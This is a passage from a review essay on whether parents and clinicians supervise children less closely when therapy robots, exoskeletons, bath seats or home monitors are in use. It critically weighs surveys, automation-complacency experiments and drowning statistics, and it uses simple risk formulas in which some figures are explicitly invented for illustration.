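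There is almost as little evidence about clinicians. In *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026) searched a decade of publications and found only three studies in which medical staff worked with a robot and reported how much they trusted it. None of the three involved children's therapy.

In the first study, 17 physicians and nurses received advice from a small humanoid robot and from a computer. They trusted the two about equally, and trusted both more when the advice was good. In the second study, 11 of 20 staff at an Estonian nursing clinic called a robot trustworthy before working with it, and two called it untrustworthy. Two weeks later, only five people answered and none called it untrustworthy, which is very weak evidence that experience builds trust.

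The third study fits Borenstein's worry better than Woods's. Thirty care workers trusted a robot more when the researchers introduced it as a character instead of a machine, and more still when its face was expressive, although neither changed what the robot could do.

Müller and colleagues write that clinicians often express low trust in automated systems, and mention mixed findings from a humanoid robot in children's rehabilitation. Some therapists plausibly leave useful robots unused, but the evidence does not show how many.

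### When watching less is reasonable

If a family accepts a robot and then watches the child less closely, Borenstein and colleagues would see a danger. But watching less can also be a sensible response to a safer machine, just as parents hold a toddler's hand on the stairs and let a ten-year-old go alone.

A simple formula shows when less watching is safe. Let *h* be the chance that a hazard arises during a session, such as the start of a fall. Let *w* be the chance that an adult is in place to stop it when it does. The chance of harm in a session is then

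risk = *h*(1 − *w*)

The following numbers are invented. With an ordinary walking frame, a child starts to fall in 2% of sessions (*h* = 0.02), and her parents are in place to catch her 95% of the time (*w* = 0.95). The risk of a harmful fall is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0010, or one in every thousand sessions. A robotic device halves the hazard to 0.01, but her parents relax and *w* drops to 0.85. The risk is now 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015, which is 50% higher than with the walking frame. If her parents had watched as closely as before, the risk would have fallen to 0.0005.

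To find how much less they could safely watch, write *h*₀ and *w*₀ for the old values and *h*₁ and *w*₁ for the new ones. The child is at least as safe as before if

*h*₁(1 − *w*₁) ≤ *h*₀(1 − *w*₀)

which rearranges to

*w*₁ ≥ 1 − (*h*₀/*h*₁)(1 − *w*₀)

In the example, the right-hand side is 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.90, so the parents could let *w* fall from 0.95 to 0.90 without making their daughter less safe than she was with the frame.

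The more carefully parents supervised before, the less they can reduce their supervision without raising the risk. If a device halves the hazard, parents who used to catch 99% of falls must still catch 98% to keep the risk from rising. Parents who caught only half could stop watching altogether, and the risk would stay as high as it was.

Automation has made some pilots complacent, and Woods accepts that this may have caused some of the largest recent accidents. But he thinks it would be wrong to give automation up, because it has made flying so much safer overall.

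Woods is less optimistic about machines that do only part of a job. He writes that in some situations a machine alone may be safest, a person alone next safest, and the two together least safe, because the person starts to rely on the machine before it is good enough. In those situations, he suggests, designers might remove the person altogether. That isn't possible with a gait trainer that needs an adult to turn it, so families are left with the combination Woods considers risky.

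The formula leaves out several things that matter in real decisions. A powered frame might make falls rarer but heavier, so each risk should be multiplied by how bad the harm would be. The device may add new hazards, such as a strap that rubs, and a parent who is well placed to catch a fall may not see the sore. The formula also does not count the benefit of walking. A child who would otherwise be sitting has almost no risk of falling without the device, so her parents could meet the condition only by watching almost perfectly. Watching takes time, and a parent may have another child to feed.

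Testing whether reduced watching has made children less safe requires measuring *h* and *w* with the device and with its alternative. That means counting the near-falls that adults caught as well as the injuries, and recording where the adult was when each hazard arose, because a parent who is absent for a tenth of the session may be absent just when the child tires.

Injury counts alone would show the overall risk, but only over a very large number of sessions. To tell the invented risk of 0.0015 from 0.0010, a study would need nearly 80,000 sessions with the device and as many without it, assuming the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference and 5% chance of a false alarm. At one session a day, the 70 users in the Trexo Home study would take about three years to complete the sessions with the device.

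### Supervision as a problem of design and staffing

If *w* turns out to be low, the reason still needs explaining. Borenstein and colleagues would look first at how much the parent trusts the device, while another tradition starts with the parent's task of supervising.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator instead of eliminating them. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, and Bainbridge saw that removing the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) describes the leftover tasks as an arbitrary collection that may not form a coherent job. Often the operator mostly monitors the system but must take over if it fails.

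Under the supervision rules in the Trexo Plus manual, an adult has to stand by for up to two hours a day, and most of that time nothing happens. A therapist who supports a child's hips by hand can feel the child tiring, but a supervisor standing beside a machine has to see it. The father who leaves the room to take a call may know that the exoskeleton can topple, and may leave because the phone rang and nobody else was at home.

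On this view, calling someone complacent explains very little. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of an explanation that only renames a problem. An investigator finds that an operator failed to check a machine, concludes that the operator was complacent, and can offer only the missed check as proof. The charge is also hard to refute after an accident, because the investigator seldom says how much checking would have been enough. A father who looks in every few minutes on a device that almost never fails may be checking it as often as the hazard warrants.

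This is a good objection to using the word carelessly, but it does not show that complacency does not exist. An experimenter can measure how often people check a machine before anything goes wrong, then make the machine more reliable while keeping the workload the same. If people check less, the machine's reliability has affected their behaviour, and the remaining question is whether they now check too little.

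Staffing decisions can reduce supervision even if no one's trust in the robot changes. Müller and colleagues cite a World Health Organization forecast of a shortage of up to 4.5 million trained health workers by 2030, and they present robots as a way to relieve the staff who remain. The hospitals with the strongest reason to buy robots may therefore have the fewest staff to supervise them. A manager who buys a robot so that one therapist can treat two children at once is planning for less supervision.

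Waiting patients add to the pressure. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) notes that research on how people work with AI generally leaves out queues and staffing levels. In its mathematical model, how much doctors rely on an algorithm affects how fast they work, and so how long patients wait. A physiotherapist with another family waiting similarly has a reason to let a robot finish its program, even if she doubts the program is right.

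For *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, Tan, Chan and Taye (2026) interviewed 16 nurses at a public hospital in Singapore that had only tried robots in small pilots, for tasks such as delivering supplies. The nurses hoped that robots would help with lifting and routine errands, but one worried that "we might over rely on it", and another asked, "Will it be a helping hand or extra workload for us?" They insisted that nurses must be able to override a robot, and they wanted training during working hours and quick technical support.

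Tan and colleagues conclude that trust has "emerged as a governance issue rather than merely being an individual attitude". They recommend that hospitals define which tasks a robot may do, when staff must call for help, what happens when the robot is out of service, and who maintains it.

The researchers based that conclusion on their interpretation of what nurses expected, and did not test whether such rules improve supervision. The nurses were all women aged 21 to 32, with less than three years' experience on average. They also worried about relying too much on robots, which suggests they thought attitudes mattered as well as rules.

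Families have even less support than a ward. At home, one parent may be the operator, the safety supervisor and the only adult available for everything else. The manufacturer and the clinic can still make that job easier or harder, for instance by setting how long a session lasts and whether a parent can pause it to answer the door. But their remedies can be too complicated, and a parent who has to remember forty pages of precautions may have less attention left for the child. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) takes Bainbridge's idea that a solution can worsen the problem it was meant to solve and extends it to training, procedures and design.

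Workload does not fully explain over-trust either. The volunteers in the mock evacuation had no task except getting out, and they still followed a robot that had led them the wrong way.

### Where the three views part

Borenstein and colleagues, Woods, and the critics who blame design and staffing would expect different answers to several factual questions:

- **Do adults watch less when a robot takes over part of a child's therapy?** Borenstein and colleagues fear that they do. Woods could accept this and still favour the robot if it reduced hazards by enough.
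- **Does belief or workload explain the change?** If parents who think highly of a robot watch less than equally busy parents who don't, over-trust is a likely cause. If the difference disappears once their workloads match, the problem lies more in how designers and clinics have arranged the job.
- **Which therapy do families choose when a robot is no better than the alternative, and which when it is better?** Borenstein and colleagues expect some families to choose the robot in the first case. Woods expects some to refuse it in the second.
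- **What do families do after they see a robot make a mistake?** The forecasting experiments suggest that they will lose confidence in it and may abandon it, and the mock evacuation suggests that they may carry on.
- **Do more children lose useful therapy through distrust than suffer harm through over-trust, and how serious is each loss?** Woods's claim that distrust costs more depends on the answer, and for children's therapy robots nobody yet has the figures.

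## Whether adults watch a child less closely during robot therapy

Nobody appears to have measured whether parents supervise a child less closely once a robot takes over part of the therapy. The nearest evidence comes from surveys of parents and clinicians about exoskeletons, laboratory experiments on people who monitor machines, and interviews with parents on hospital wards. The surveys covered the relevant people but collected only their opinions, and the experiments recorded the behaviour of people who sat at screens and had no child to look after.

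### What parents said about exoskeletons

Borenstein and colleagues surveyed parents on 18 and 19 January 2017, recruited through Facebook groups about assistive technology, special-education technology and children with special needs. They kept the answers of 97 parents of children with a disability affecting movement, muscle control or balance. The children's average age was just under nine.

One question was how much parents would trust their child to deal with a risky situation, such as stairs, in a robotic exoskeleton. They answered as follows:

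| Answer | Share of parents |
|---|---|
| Very concerned | 4% |
| Somewhat concerned | 12% |
| Some concern, but would also trust the child | 22% |
| Would typically trust the child | 53% |
| Would completely trust the child | 9% |

The researchers reported that more than 62% of parents would typically or completely trust their child. They took this as a sign of possible over-trust and suggested that parents may need reminders not to leave a child unattended in an exoskeleton.

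The question was about the child, however, as the researchers acknowledge. They argue that the answers still show how parents see the child and the machine together, and that parents may accept more risk from the two together than from the child alone. To show that parents accept more risk, the researchers would have had to ask about the same child on the same stairs without the exoskeleton. A mother might also trust her son to handle the stairs because she knows he would stop at the bottom and call her.

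Parents also ticked the activities they thought their child would try in an exoskeleton. Of the 97 parents, 83 ticked walking, 59 running, 27 climbing and 16 jumping. Exoskeletons at the time could manage only slow walking, so Borenstein and colleagues counted 102 of the 185 ticks as activities that were beyond the device or dangerous for the child. That total counts some parents two or three times. Parents were also predicting what their child would try, not saying what they would allow, and a parent who expects a child to try climbing has a good reason to stay close.

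Most parents wrote that they worried about falls and injuries. One feared that the exoskeleton would give her daughter "false confidence", and another feared that the frame itself would hurt their daughter if she fell. At least these two parents did not think the exoskeleton would keep their child safe.

The answers about alerts are more relevant to supervision. If the child got into a risky situation, 48% of parents wanted to be the first to know, while 41% wanted the device to warn the child first. Asked how the warning should reach them, 46% chose a phone call or text message, 30% a sound from the robot, 16% a visual signal and 8% a message through the health-care provider. The preference for phone alerts might mean that many parents expected to be away from the child, though perhaps only because the child would be at school. Of the 97 parents, 77 had ticked school as a place where the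 exoskeleton would be used, and 48 had ticked home. None of the questions was about how closely parents would watch at home.

The sample is odd. Seventy-two respondents were men and 24 were women, and about two-thirds had a master's or other advanced degree. The researchers had expected recruitment to take weeks, but it took two days. Most surprisingly, 75% of parents said their child had already used a robotic exoskeleton, at a time when the devices were expensive and children mostly met them in clinics. The Facebook groups may have attracted enthusiasts. Some parents may also have counted an ordinary brace as an exoskeleton, although the researchers linked to a picture of one. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not rule out repeat responses.

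### How clinicians' answers differed

Between October and December 2017, the same three researchers and a colleague surveyed 78 clinicians who treat children with movement disabilities. On a five-point scale, the clinicians' average trust in a child to use an exoskeleton safely outside the clinic was 2.4, compared with 3.5 for the parents. About 57% of clinicians were somewhat or very concerned that the child would not use it safely. Clinicians were also more likely to think a child would try to climb (61.5%, compared with 27.6% of parents).

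The clinicians were asked how far they trusted a parent to monitor a child in an exoskeleton outside the clinic. 10% trusted the parent completely, 40% trusted the parent somewhat, 31% had some concern but would still trust the parent, and 19% were concerned that the parent might not monitor the child. These opinions were mostly not based on experience with the devices, since only about a quarter of the clinicians worked with children who used them.

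Sixty-four percent of respondents thought parents would trust an exoskeleton to keep their child safe, while 41% thought health-care providers would.

The gap between 2.4 and 3.5 is hard to interpret because the two groups answered different questions. Parents considered their own child in a risky situation, while clinicians considered an unspecified child using the device outside the clinic. Neither question specified whether an adult would be present. Parents may also know that their child doesn't tend to climb.

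Experience with exoskeletons accounts for much of the gap. The table gives average trust scores, with the number of people in brackets.

| | Experience with a child in an exoskeleton | No such experience |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | 3.77 (72) | 2.85 (24) |
| Clinicians | 2.50 (20) | 2.33 (58) |

The parents' high average comes mainly from the 72 who said their child had used an exoskeleton. Parents and clinicians without this experience did not differ significantly. The parents' reports of exoskeleton use are also the most doubtful answers in the survey.

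If those parents did have the experience they reported, it could have raised their trust for good or bad reasons. They may have learned how their child behaves in the device and what the device can do. They may also have seen it work well on a level clinic floor, with a therapist nearby, and expected too much of it on stairs at home. Or they may have let their child try it because they already trusted the technology. Researchers could separate these explanations by questioning the same parents before and after their child used an exoskeleton, and by checking whether experience made them better at predicting what the exoskeleton could not do.

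Two other patterns suggest that parents were judging both the child and the exoskeleton. Trust was higher among parents who considered their child less adventurous and among parents who were comfortable with new technology. Both correlations were modest, at 0.28.

The survey's reputation is now stronger than its findings justify. Helmi, Sloane and colleagues, in *Clinician Perspectives on Autonomy and Trust in Robots for Pediatric Interventions*, summarise it as finding that most parents "tend to overtrust the functionality and reliability of exoskeletons", but the parents rated neither functionality nor reliability.

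Helmi and colleagues' own interviews, held in 2022 with 11 children's clinicians in the north-western United States, are more informative about who is expected to watch the child. All 11 said they would be more comfortable with a robot if a parent was also in the room. Only two said outright that they would trust a fully autonomous robot, and one more would do so after learning how it worked. Three had ever used a robot with patients, so most were predicting what they would do.

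These clinicians do not seem inclined to let a robot replace an adult. But they also wanted parents present for other kinds of therapy, so the preference may have little to do with robots. Having both a parent and a clinician in the room could even create a new gap in supervision if each assumes the other is watching.

### How people monitor a machine that usually works

The surveys do not show whether trust changes how people watch. In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide when a machine fails and count how often people notice.

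In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

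After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. But when monitoring the system was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently whether the routine's reliability was constant or varied.

This is good evidence that complacency is real, and it shows to expect it when the person watching has other tasks. A parent who only has to watch a gait trainer may watch it well, at least for half an hour, but one who is also cooking and helping another child with homework is more like the participants who missed failures. The 20-minute figure is also discouraging, since Trexo Robotics allows sessions of an hour. The comparison is loose, though, because a child can cry out or wobble, while the simulated malfunctions were much easier to overlook.

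People notice more failures when a machine is less reliable, but still fewer than when they do the whole task by hand, according to a study cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*. The same paper mentions research in which people who trusted a system more monitored it less effectively. Borenstein and his colleagues' worry depends on trust reducing monitoring, but infrequent monitoring could also preserve trust, because someone who rarely checks a machine sees few of its failures.

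Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, measured trust and how busy people were. Eleven college students supervised a simulated robot that collected groceries from shelves while they also had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball. The robot succeeded in 96% of easy pickups and 75% of pickups with an obstacle in the way. Students could interrupt it at any time and take over with a joystick.

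The students interrupted the robot at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in the researchers' earlier experiment, where people had no second task. Mangalindan and Srivastava think divided attention may explain the difference, though different people took part in the two experiments. The robot's mistakes had a modest effect on trust, which averaged 7.4 on an 11-point scale after a successful pickup and 6.6 after a failed one.

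From these data the researchers estimated how likely a student was to leave the robot alone during a difficult pickup:

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(0.20*T* + 0.40*G* − 2.7))

Here *T* is trust in the robot and *G* is engagement in the ball task, inferred from how well the student tracked the ball. Both range from roughly zero to ten. A student with a trust of 7 and an engagement of 8 leaves the robot alone 87% of the time. That figure drops to 75% if trust falls four points, to 3, or if engagement falls two points, to 6. A one-point change in engagement therefore had about twice the effect of a one-point change in trust.

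This slightly favours the critics who blame a supervisor's workload over those who blame her beliefs. The evidence is limited because the formula was estimated from only eleven students, and a point of trust may not be comparable to a point of engagement. Interruptions also don't show how closely a student was watching, since she could have followed the robot closely and decided, often correctly, to let it carry on. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) describes a related experiment in which people choose whether a robot should deliver medicines by itself or under their remote control, and also have to count medicines. That choice measures their willingness to hand over a job, but not how closely they would supervise the robot afterwards.

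Some people keep looking but still miss more. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search pictures of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, and the other believed that a robot arm had already checked their boards. The pictures were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers knew where each person had looked and for how long.

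The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards, then missed five on the last 80. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while people who worked after the robot found 3.3. Yet both groups searched almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working with the robot looked at the boards less attentively.

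This means that staying in the room and facing the child may not be enough. A parent who has become less attentive may also not know it, and could sincerely tell a researcher that she watches as carefully as ever.

The robot still improved the inspection overall. It marked 91 of the 96 defects. If people working alone missed those 91 as often as they missed the five it left unmarked, they would have overlooked about 15. People working with the robot overlooked 1.7 on average, assuming they accepted its correct marks. In terms of the earlier risk formula, the hazard fell by much more than the watching did. The same may not hold for a gait trainer, which moves a child's legs but does far less to detect trouble than a robot built for inspection.

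### Parents who did not leave the watching to technology

Parents at a children's hospital in Liverpool welcomed a new monitoring system but said they kept watching their children themselves. Saron, Carter and colleagues (2022), in *Parents’ experiences and perceptions*, interviewed 36 of them by telephone. Thirty-three were mothers, almost the reverse of the proportion in the exoskeleton survey. Nineteen had a child who became so ill on the ward that staff made an emergency transfer to a high dependency or intensive care unit.

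The DETECT system ran on iPods that nurses carried. A nurse entered the child's vital signs at the bedside, and the software scored the risk of deterioration. A high score prompted staff to check more often, ask for a medical review or call the resuscitation team. The nurse also asked whether the parents were concerned and recorded the answer.

Every parent accepted the technology, and several thought it would reduce human error. But none thought that staff alone were responsible for looking out for the child. Some described staying for up to 24 hours a day. They watched for changes in skin colour, laboured breathing, grunts of pain and a loss of the child's usual cheekiness, and some believed they could spot trouble before the nurses did. One parent said their child could "look very well but be very poorly".

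These interviews count against the idea that people who admire a technology will necessarily watch less. They are weaker evidence about how closely parents would watch a child using a therapy robot. A parent is unlikely to tell an interviewer that she stopped paying attention to her sick child, and research nurses may have found it easier to recruit parents who spent a lot of time on the ward. These parents also had a strong reason to stay alert because their children were ill enough to be in hospital, a reason that parents would not have during a home exoskeleton session after weeks without an accident.

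DETECT also left parents with plenty to do. One parent said that nurses took readings every two or three hours on the ward, so nobody could reasonably think the iPod was monitoring the child in between. An exoskeleton supports the child continuously, and a robot coach talks to her throughout the session, so either could give a parent the impression that the device is looking after her.

The interviews contain hints that parents relax when they trust whoever has taken over. One said a nurse's good care allowed them to return to "parent mode". Others relied partly on the bedside monitors, and one described checking on the child as "just a case of looking at the screen". A mother said she would not have left her son's side if she hadn't felt he was getting better. Saron and colleagues did not observe whether these parents watched less as a result, or whether it would have mattered.

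### What researchers have observed during robot sessions

Several teams have observed therapy robots with a parent or therapist present, but they were interested in how the children behaved.

At a rehabilitation centre in Kazakhstan, researchers filmed 16 autistic children aged 5 to 12 during sessions with NAO, a small humanoid robot. They asked parents to skip some sessions so they could compare the children's behaviour with and without them. Most parents who attended either encouraged their child to join in or just watched. The researchers coded the children's gaze, speech and engagement, among other behaviours, in more than 25 hours of video and found no overall difference between sessions with and without parents.

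Even a direct measure of the parents' attention would have been hard to interpret there, because a parent could have stopped watching without leaving the child unsupervised. A therapist was in the room throughout and was responsible for the child's safety, while a researcher behind a screen controlled the robot.

Another team put an autonomous robot in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month. Each day, the child, a caregiver and the robot spent 30 minutes together on activities such as storytelling and seeing things from another person's point of view. Because the caregivers took part, they avoided the long idle periods that make monitoring difficult. The study could not show what they would have done if the robot could have run the sessions without them.

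Researchers have also analysed where autistic children and their caregivers looked during robot sessions, and found that the robot encouraged eye contact and shared attention between them, as intended. The same kind of recording could show how much of a session a parent spends looking at the child, the robot or a phone. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes how researchers already track people's gaze when they use automated systems, by counting how often they look at the area where the machine is working and timing each look. People generally look less when they trust the machine more.

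Measuring gaze alone would miss the students who searched the circuit boards thoroughly and still overlooked defects. More detailed eye measurements might help. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* treats giving up on a supervisory task and becoming less alert during it as separate lapses with different patterns of eye movement. A simpler test would time how long parents take to respond to a harmless prearranged signal, such as a light on the child's sleeve. Researchers could compare response times in the first and eighth weeks, both with a robotic gait trainer and with an ordinary walking frame. If parents' responses slowed only with the robot, that would be evidence that it had changed how they watch.

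### What happens when an adult notices too late

How much a lapse in supervision matters depends on how quickly the harm develops. A fall takes about a second, so an adult can catch the child only if already within reach. A father who looks in from the next room every few minutes gives the child almost no protection against a fall.

Adults usually have more time to respond to pain and exhaustion. If a parent checks every ten minutes and recognises distress as soon as she sees it, a child whose distress begins at a random moment will wait five minutes on average and ten at most. During that time, an exoskeleton may keep moving a sore leg, or a child may keep repeating a painful exercise because a robot coach tells her to. The wait is longer if the parent looks but misses a wince, as the circuit-board inspectors missed defects.

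An adult who notices a problem must still understand it and choose the right response. *Distinct oculomotor signatures* describes how people who have become passive supervisors of an automated system may struggle with both. For example, a parent who looks up to find her daughter leaning sideways has to work out whether to press stop, hold the child or loosen a strap.

In the parent survey, 14% thought the best response to a risky situation was for the exoskeleton to stop working, and 36% of the clinicians chose the same option. Borenstein and colleagues point out that this could seriously hurt a child who is climbing at the time. A phone alert would avoid that danger, but the parent would still have to reach the child.

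## What bath seats and baby monitors show about reduced supervision

Nobody appears to have recorded a death in which an adult had left a child alone with a therapy robot, so there is little to study. Baby bath seats, however, have a long record of drownings. These plastic seats, usually with suction cups underneath, keep a baby upright in the tub and leave the adult's hands free for washing. Around 2000, Americans had up to two million of them in use, and investigators looked into many of the drownings.

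Paediatricians have a similar worry about home monitors for sleeping babies. Psychologists have also studied whether parents let children take more risks when they wear a helmet or pads. None of these products is a robot, so the findings can only suggest how families might behave around one.

### Deaths in bath seats

*The role of bathtub seats and rings in infant drowning deaths* (Rauchschwalbe, Brenner and Smith, 1997) described 32 American drownings from 1983 to 1995. The babies were 5 to 15 months old, and in over 90% of cases an adult had stopped supervising. According to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), where Rauchschwalbe worked, the absences lasted from 1 to 35 minutes and averaged 6 minutes. Of the adults who left, 24% went to use the phone, 24% to see to other children, 17% to fetch a towel or clothes, and 17% to do a household chore. The father who took a phone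 call while his daughter stood in her exoskeleton had one of the two most common reasons.

Rauchschwalbe and colleagues suspected that bath seats made adults more likely to leave a baby. Parents in focus groups had said they would be more likely to leave a baby who was in a seat. The manufacturer Fisher-Price told the regulator that it had stopped selling seats because in normal use they "seemed to imply that supervision was not necessary".

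CPSC's *Bath Seats; Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2003) describes how parents justify a short absence. Some felt they were still attending to the baby if they could hear what was going on from the next room. This is a dangerous mistake because a drowning baby does not splash or cry, as the British safety charity RoSPA notes on its advice page *Baby bath seats*. The regulator also thought that parents relied too heavily on earlier baths in which the baby had stayed in the seat, which fits this literature's definition of complacency.

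By October 2003, CPSC knew of 106 deaths, and no caregiver was present at 103 of them. Health Canada (2006) had received 12 reports of deaths since 1991, all of babies left unattended.

These percentages do not show that bath seats make adults leave. In CPSC (2001), Commissioner Thomas Moore described a 1974 study, done before bath seats were common, which found that well over 90% of bathtub drownings happened when someone had left the child alone. An adult who is present will usually lift a baby out in time, so in almost any set of drownings, most of the babies will have been alone. The 1974 study recommended the bath seat as its first accessory for preventing drownings.

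The accident reports show how much an adult's presence matters once a device fails. CPSC had 32 reports of deaths in which a bath seat tipped over, and an adult was present in only two of them. In most of its 85 reports of seats tipping over without a death, an adult was with the baby.

Clay Mann, an injury researcher at the University of Utah, compared drownings in bath seats with drownings in bathtubs. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, summarised the results in March 2004 when it asked for a ban on bath seats. Adults who used a seat had filled the bath deeper and were more likely to have chosen to leave the baby. *Baby Bath Seats Give Parents False Sense of Safety* (Consumer Federation of America, 2000), which announced an earlier petition for a ban, gives leaving to do household chores as an example of such a choice.

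Mary Sheila Gall, another commissioner, found the study unpersuasive. It existed only as a set of slides, and it depended on the memories of people who had just lost a child.

Mann's comparison is also limited because every baby in both groups had died. If a seat kept a baby upright while an adult left briefly, that baby would survive and never enter the data. Long, deliberate absences and deep water would then account for a larger share of the deaths in seats. Mann could therefore have found this pattern even if seats saved lives and changed nobody's behaviour.

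### Whether seats raise the risk of drowning

To compare the risks, a researcher also needs to know how many babies use seats and come to no harm. Kimberly Thompson, a researcher at the Harvard School of Public Health, attempted this for American babies aged 6 to 10 months. For the years 1994 to 1998, Thompson (2003) counted 40 bathtub drownings with a seat and 78 without one, and estimated from sales and surveys that about 45% of babies that age used seats. This gives an odds ratio:

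(40/78) ÷ (0.45/0.55) = 0.51 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.63

The first fraction is the odds that a drowned baby had been using a seat, and the second is the odds that any baby of that age used one. If seats made no difference, the ratio would be 1. A ratio of about 0.6 means that babies with seats drowned at a lower rate than babies without them. Consumers Union quotes a population of 19.5 million babies from the study, which gives a risk of about 4.6 drownings per million babies with seats and 7.3 per million without.

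Thompson gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 0.9 and concluded cautiously that seats either have no effect or give some slight, unexplained protection. Her result depends heavily on the 45%, however. CPSC cites a survey in which about 33% of new mothers owned a seat. Consumers Union objected that some owners may not use theirs, which would lower the share further. The same 118 deaths then give quite different answers:

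| Share of babies assumed to use a seat | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 45% (Thompson's estimate) | 0.63 |
| 33% (share of new mothers who owned a seat) | 1.04 |
| 25% (invented, to allow for unused seats) | 1.54 |

Thompson's estimate has some independent support. In *Parental survey of beliefs and practices about bathing and water safety* (2007), 46% of 136 caregivers said they used a bath seat, although the researchers surveyed whoever was convenient to reach.

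Consumers Union also objected that some babies without seats are bathed in a sink or a baby tub, and thought that accounting for this might make seats look worse. That adjustment alone would make them look better. If only half of the babies without seats ever went into a bathtub, the 78 deaths would have occurred among half as many babies, and the odds ratio would fall to about 0.3. The objection is stronger for families who would otherwise have used the sink but may use the bathtub because they own a seat, since their risk should be compared with the risk in a sink.

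Confounding could also distort the ratio if something other than the seat affects both who uses one and who drowns. According to *Correlates of Unsupervised Bathing of Infants*, parents with two or more children are more likely to leave a baby alone in the bath.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that seats have no effect, that half of babies have an older sibling, and that those babies drown three times as often as only children. If 30% of babies with older siblings use seats, compared with 60% of only children, 45% of all babies use one, as in Thompson's estimate. The odds ratio is then 0.73, and seats appear to prevent about a quarter of drownings. If the two percentages are swapped, the ratio is 1.35 and seats appear dangerous. Nobody knows which way the real bias ran. Nearly half of the seats that new and expectant mothers owned were borrowed or had served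 an older child, so first-time parents were certainly not the only users.

CPSC staff estimated that bath seats carried a higher risk than bathtubs alone for babies of 5 to 7 months and a lower risk for babies of 8 to 10 months. Across the whole age range, they estimated that the risk was almost 40% lower with a seat.

One possible explanation, which no one seems to have tested, is that an adult has to hold a baby who can barely sit, so a seat lets the adult walk away. An older baby can sit in the bath without a seat, so the adult can leave either way, and the seat may then keep the baby upright for a while.

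### How both findings can be true

Rauchschwalbe and colleagues suspected that adults leave babies alone more often when they use a bath seat. Thompson found no sign that the seats raise the overall risk. Both can be right if a seat gives some protection to a baby who is alone. As with the walking frame and the robotic device discussed earlier, people can watch less without raising the risk if the device reduces the hazard enough.

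Suppose adults with bath seats left their babies alone 1.5 times as often as other adults did. For the overall risk to be 0.63 of what it would otherwise be, the seat would have to cut the danger of each absence to 0.42 of its former level (0.63 ÷ 1.5). That is conceivable, since the seat usually holds a baby's head above water. Leaving the room would still not be justified, because a baby with both a seat and an attentive adult would be safer than a baby with only one of them.

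The 1.5 is the missing figure. CPSC wrote that to show that seats lead parents to leave, researchers would need to know how many parents leave babies alone in the bath with a seat and without one, and "these data do not exist". Gall argued that if seats encouraged absences, drownings should have risen as more families bought them. Instead, the risk stayed level in the 1980s and fell in the 1990s. But many other things, including better warnings to parents, could have reduced drownings in those years.

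*Effectiveness of interventions to prevent drowning among children under age 20 years*, a review of worldwide research, found no new evidence on whether bath seats prevent drowning. It notes that a 2008 world report had classed using them for this purpose as harmful, based on the 32 American deaths and six in Australia. Neither set of deaths had a comparison group. In the United States, CPSC's *Safety Standards* made a safety standard for bath seats mandatory from December 2010 and allowed the seats to stay on the market.

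Recent British figures are similarly inconclusive. RoSPA reports that 14 babies under one drowned in the bath in England between 2019 and 2025, and that at least nine were using a seat. *Water safety charity issues warning as new survey shows most parents mistake* (2024), from the lifesaving charity RLSS UK, reports a survey of 1,003 parents of children under five, in which 64% of those with a baby under one were using a seat. The odds ratio comparing seat use among the babies who drowned with seat use in the survey is (9/5) ÷ (0.64/0.36), or almost exactly 1. With so few deaths, moving one from one group to the other would change the ratio to about 0.75 or 1.4.

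The survey gives better evidence of what parents believe. RLSS UK found that 72% of the parents it questioned thought bath seats are designed to keep babies safe, which they are not. Some may have meant only that the seat stops a baby from slipping about during washing. A parent who leaves the room because she thinks the seat is a safety device over-trusts it, but the survey results do not show how many parents do this.

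### Home monitors and complacency

Home breathing and heart monitors sound an alarm but do not support the baby. Many parents want one because they fear sudden infant death. *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome on Facebook* examined online discussions among mothers and found that they often recommended monitors to one another to cope with that fear. One brand, Owlet, came up 112 times.

The American Academy of Pediatrics advises families not to rely on home monitors. In the academy's policy statement, Moon (2022) reports that no data show that these monitors reduce deaths. Moon is also concerned that they will lead to "parent complacency" and make families less careful about safe sleep practices, such as putting the baby on its back on a firm, flat surface. The academy's public summary, *Safe Sleep*, warns of a false sense of security from any product that claims to make sleep safer.

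The policy cites no study that measured this complacency, and nobody appears to have published one. The opposite effect is also plausible, because a parent frightened enough to buy a monitor may check the baby more often than most parents do. Researchers could find out by randomly giving monitors to half of a group of families and recording how all the babies slept.

The Academy's caution is still sensible. A bath seat may make up for some lost supervision by holding the baby upright, but if a monitor does nothing to prevent deaths, even a small drop in care leaves the baby worse off. The same would be true of a therapy robot whose alerts reassured parents without preventing falls.

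### What parents allow when a child wears protective gear

Borenstein and colleagues asked parents about a child in an exoskeleton, but not about the same child without one. Researchers who study helmets and pads have made that comparison. In a telephone survey, parents said how much risk they would allow their school-age child in seven common play situations, such as how fast the child could cycle or how high they could climb. In all seven, parents said they would allow more risk with safety gear than without it. Psychologists call this risk compensation, which means accepting more risk because one feels protected.

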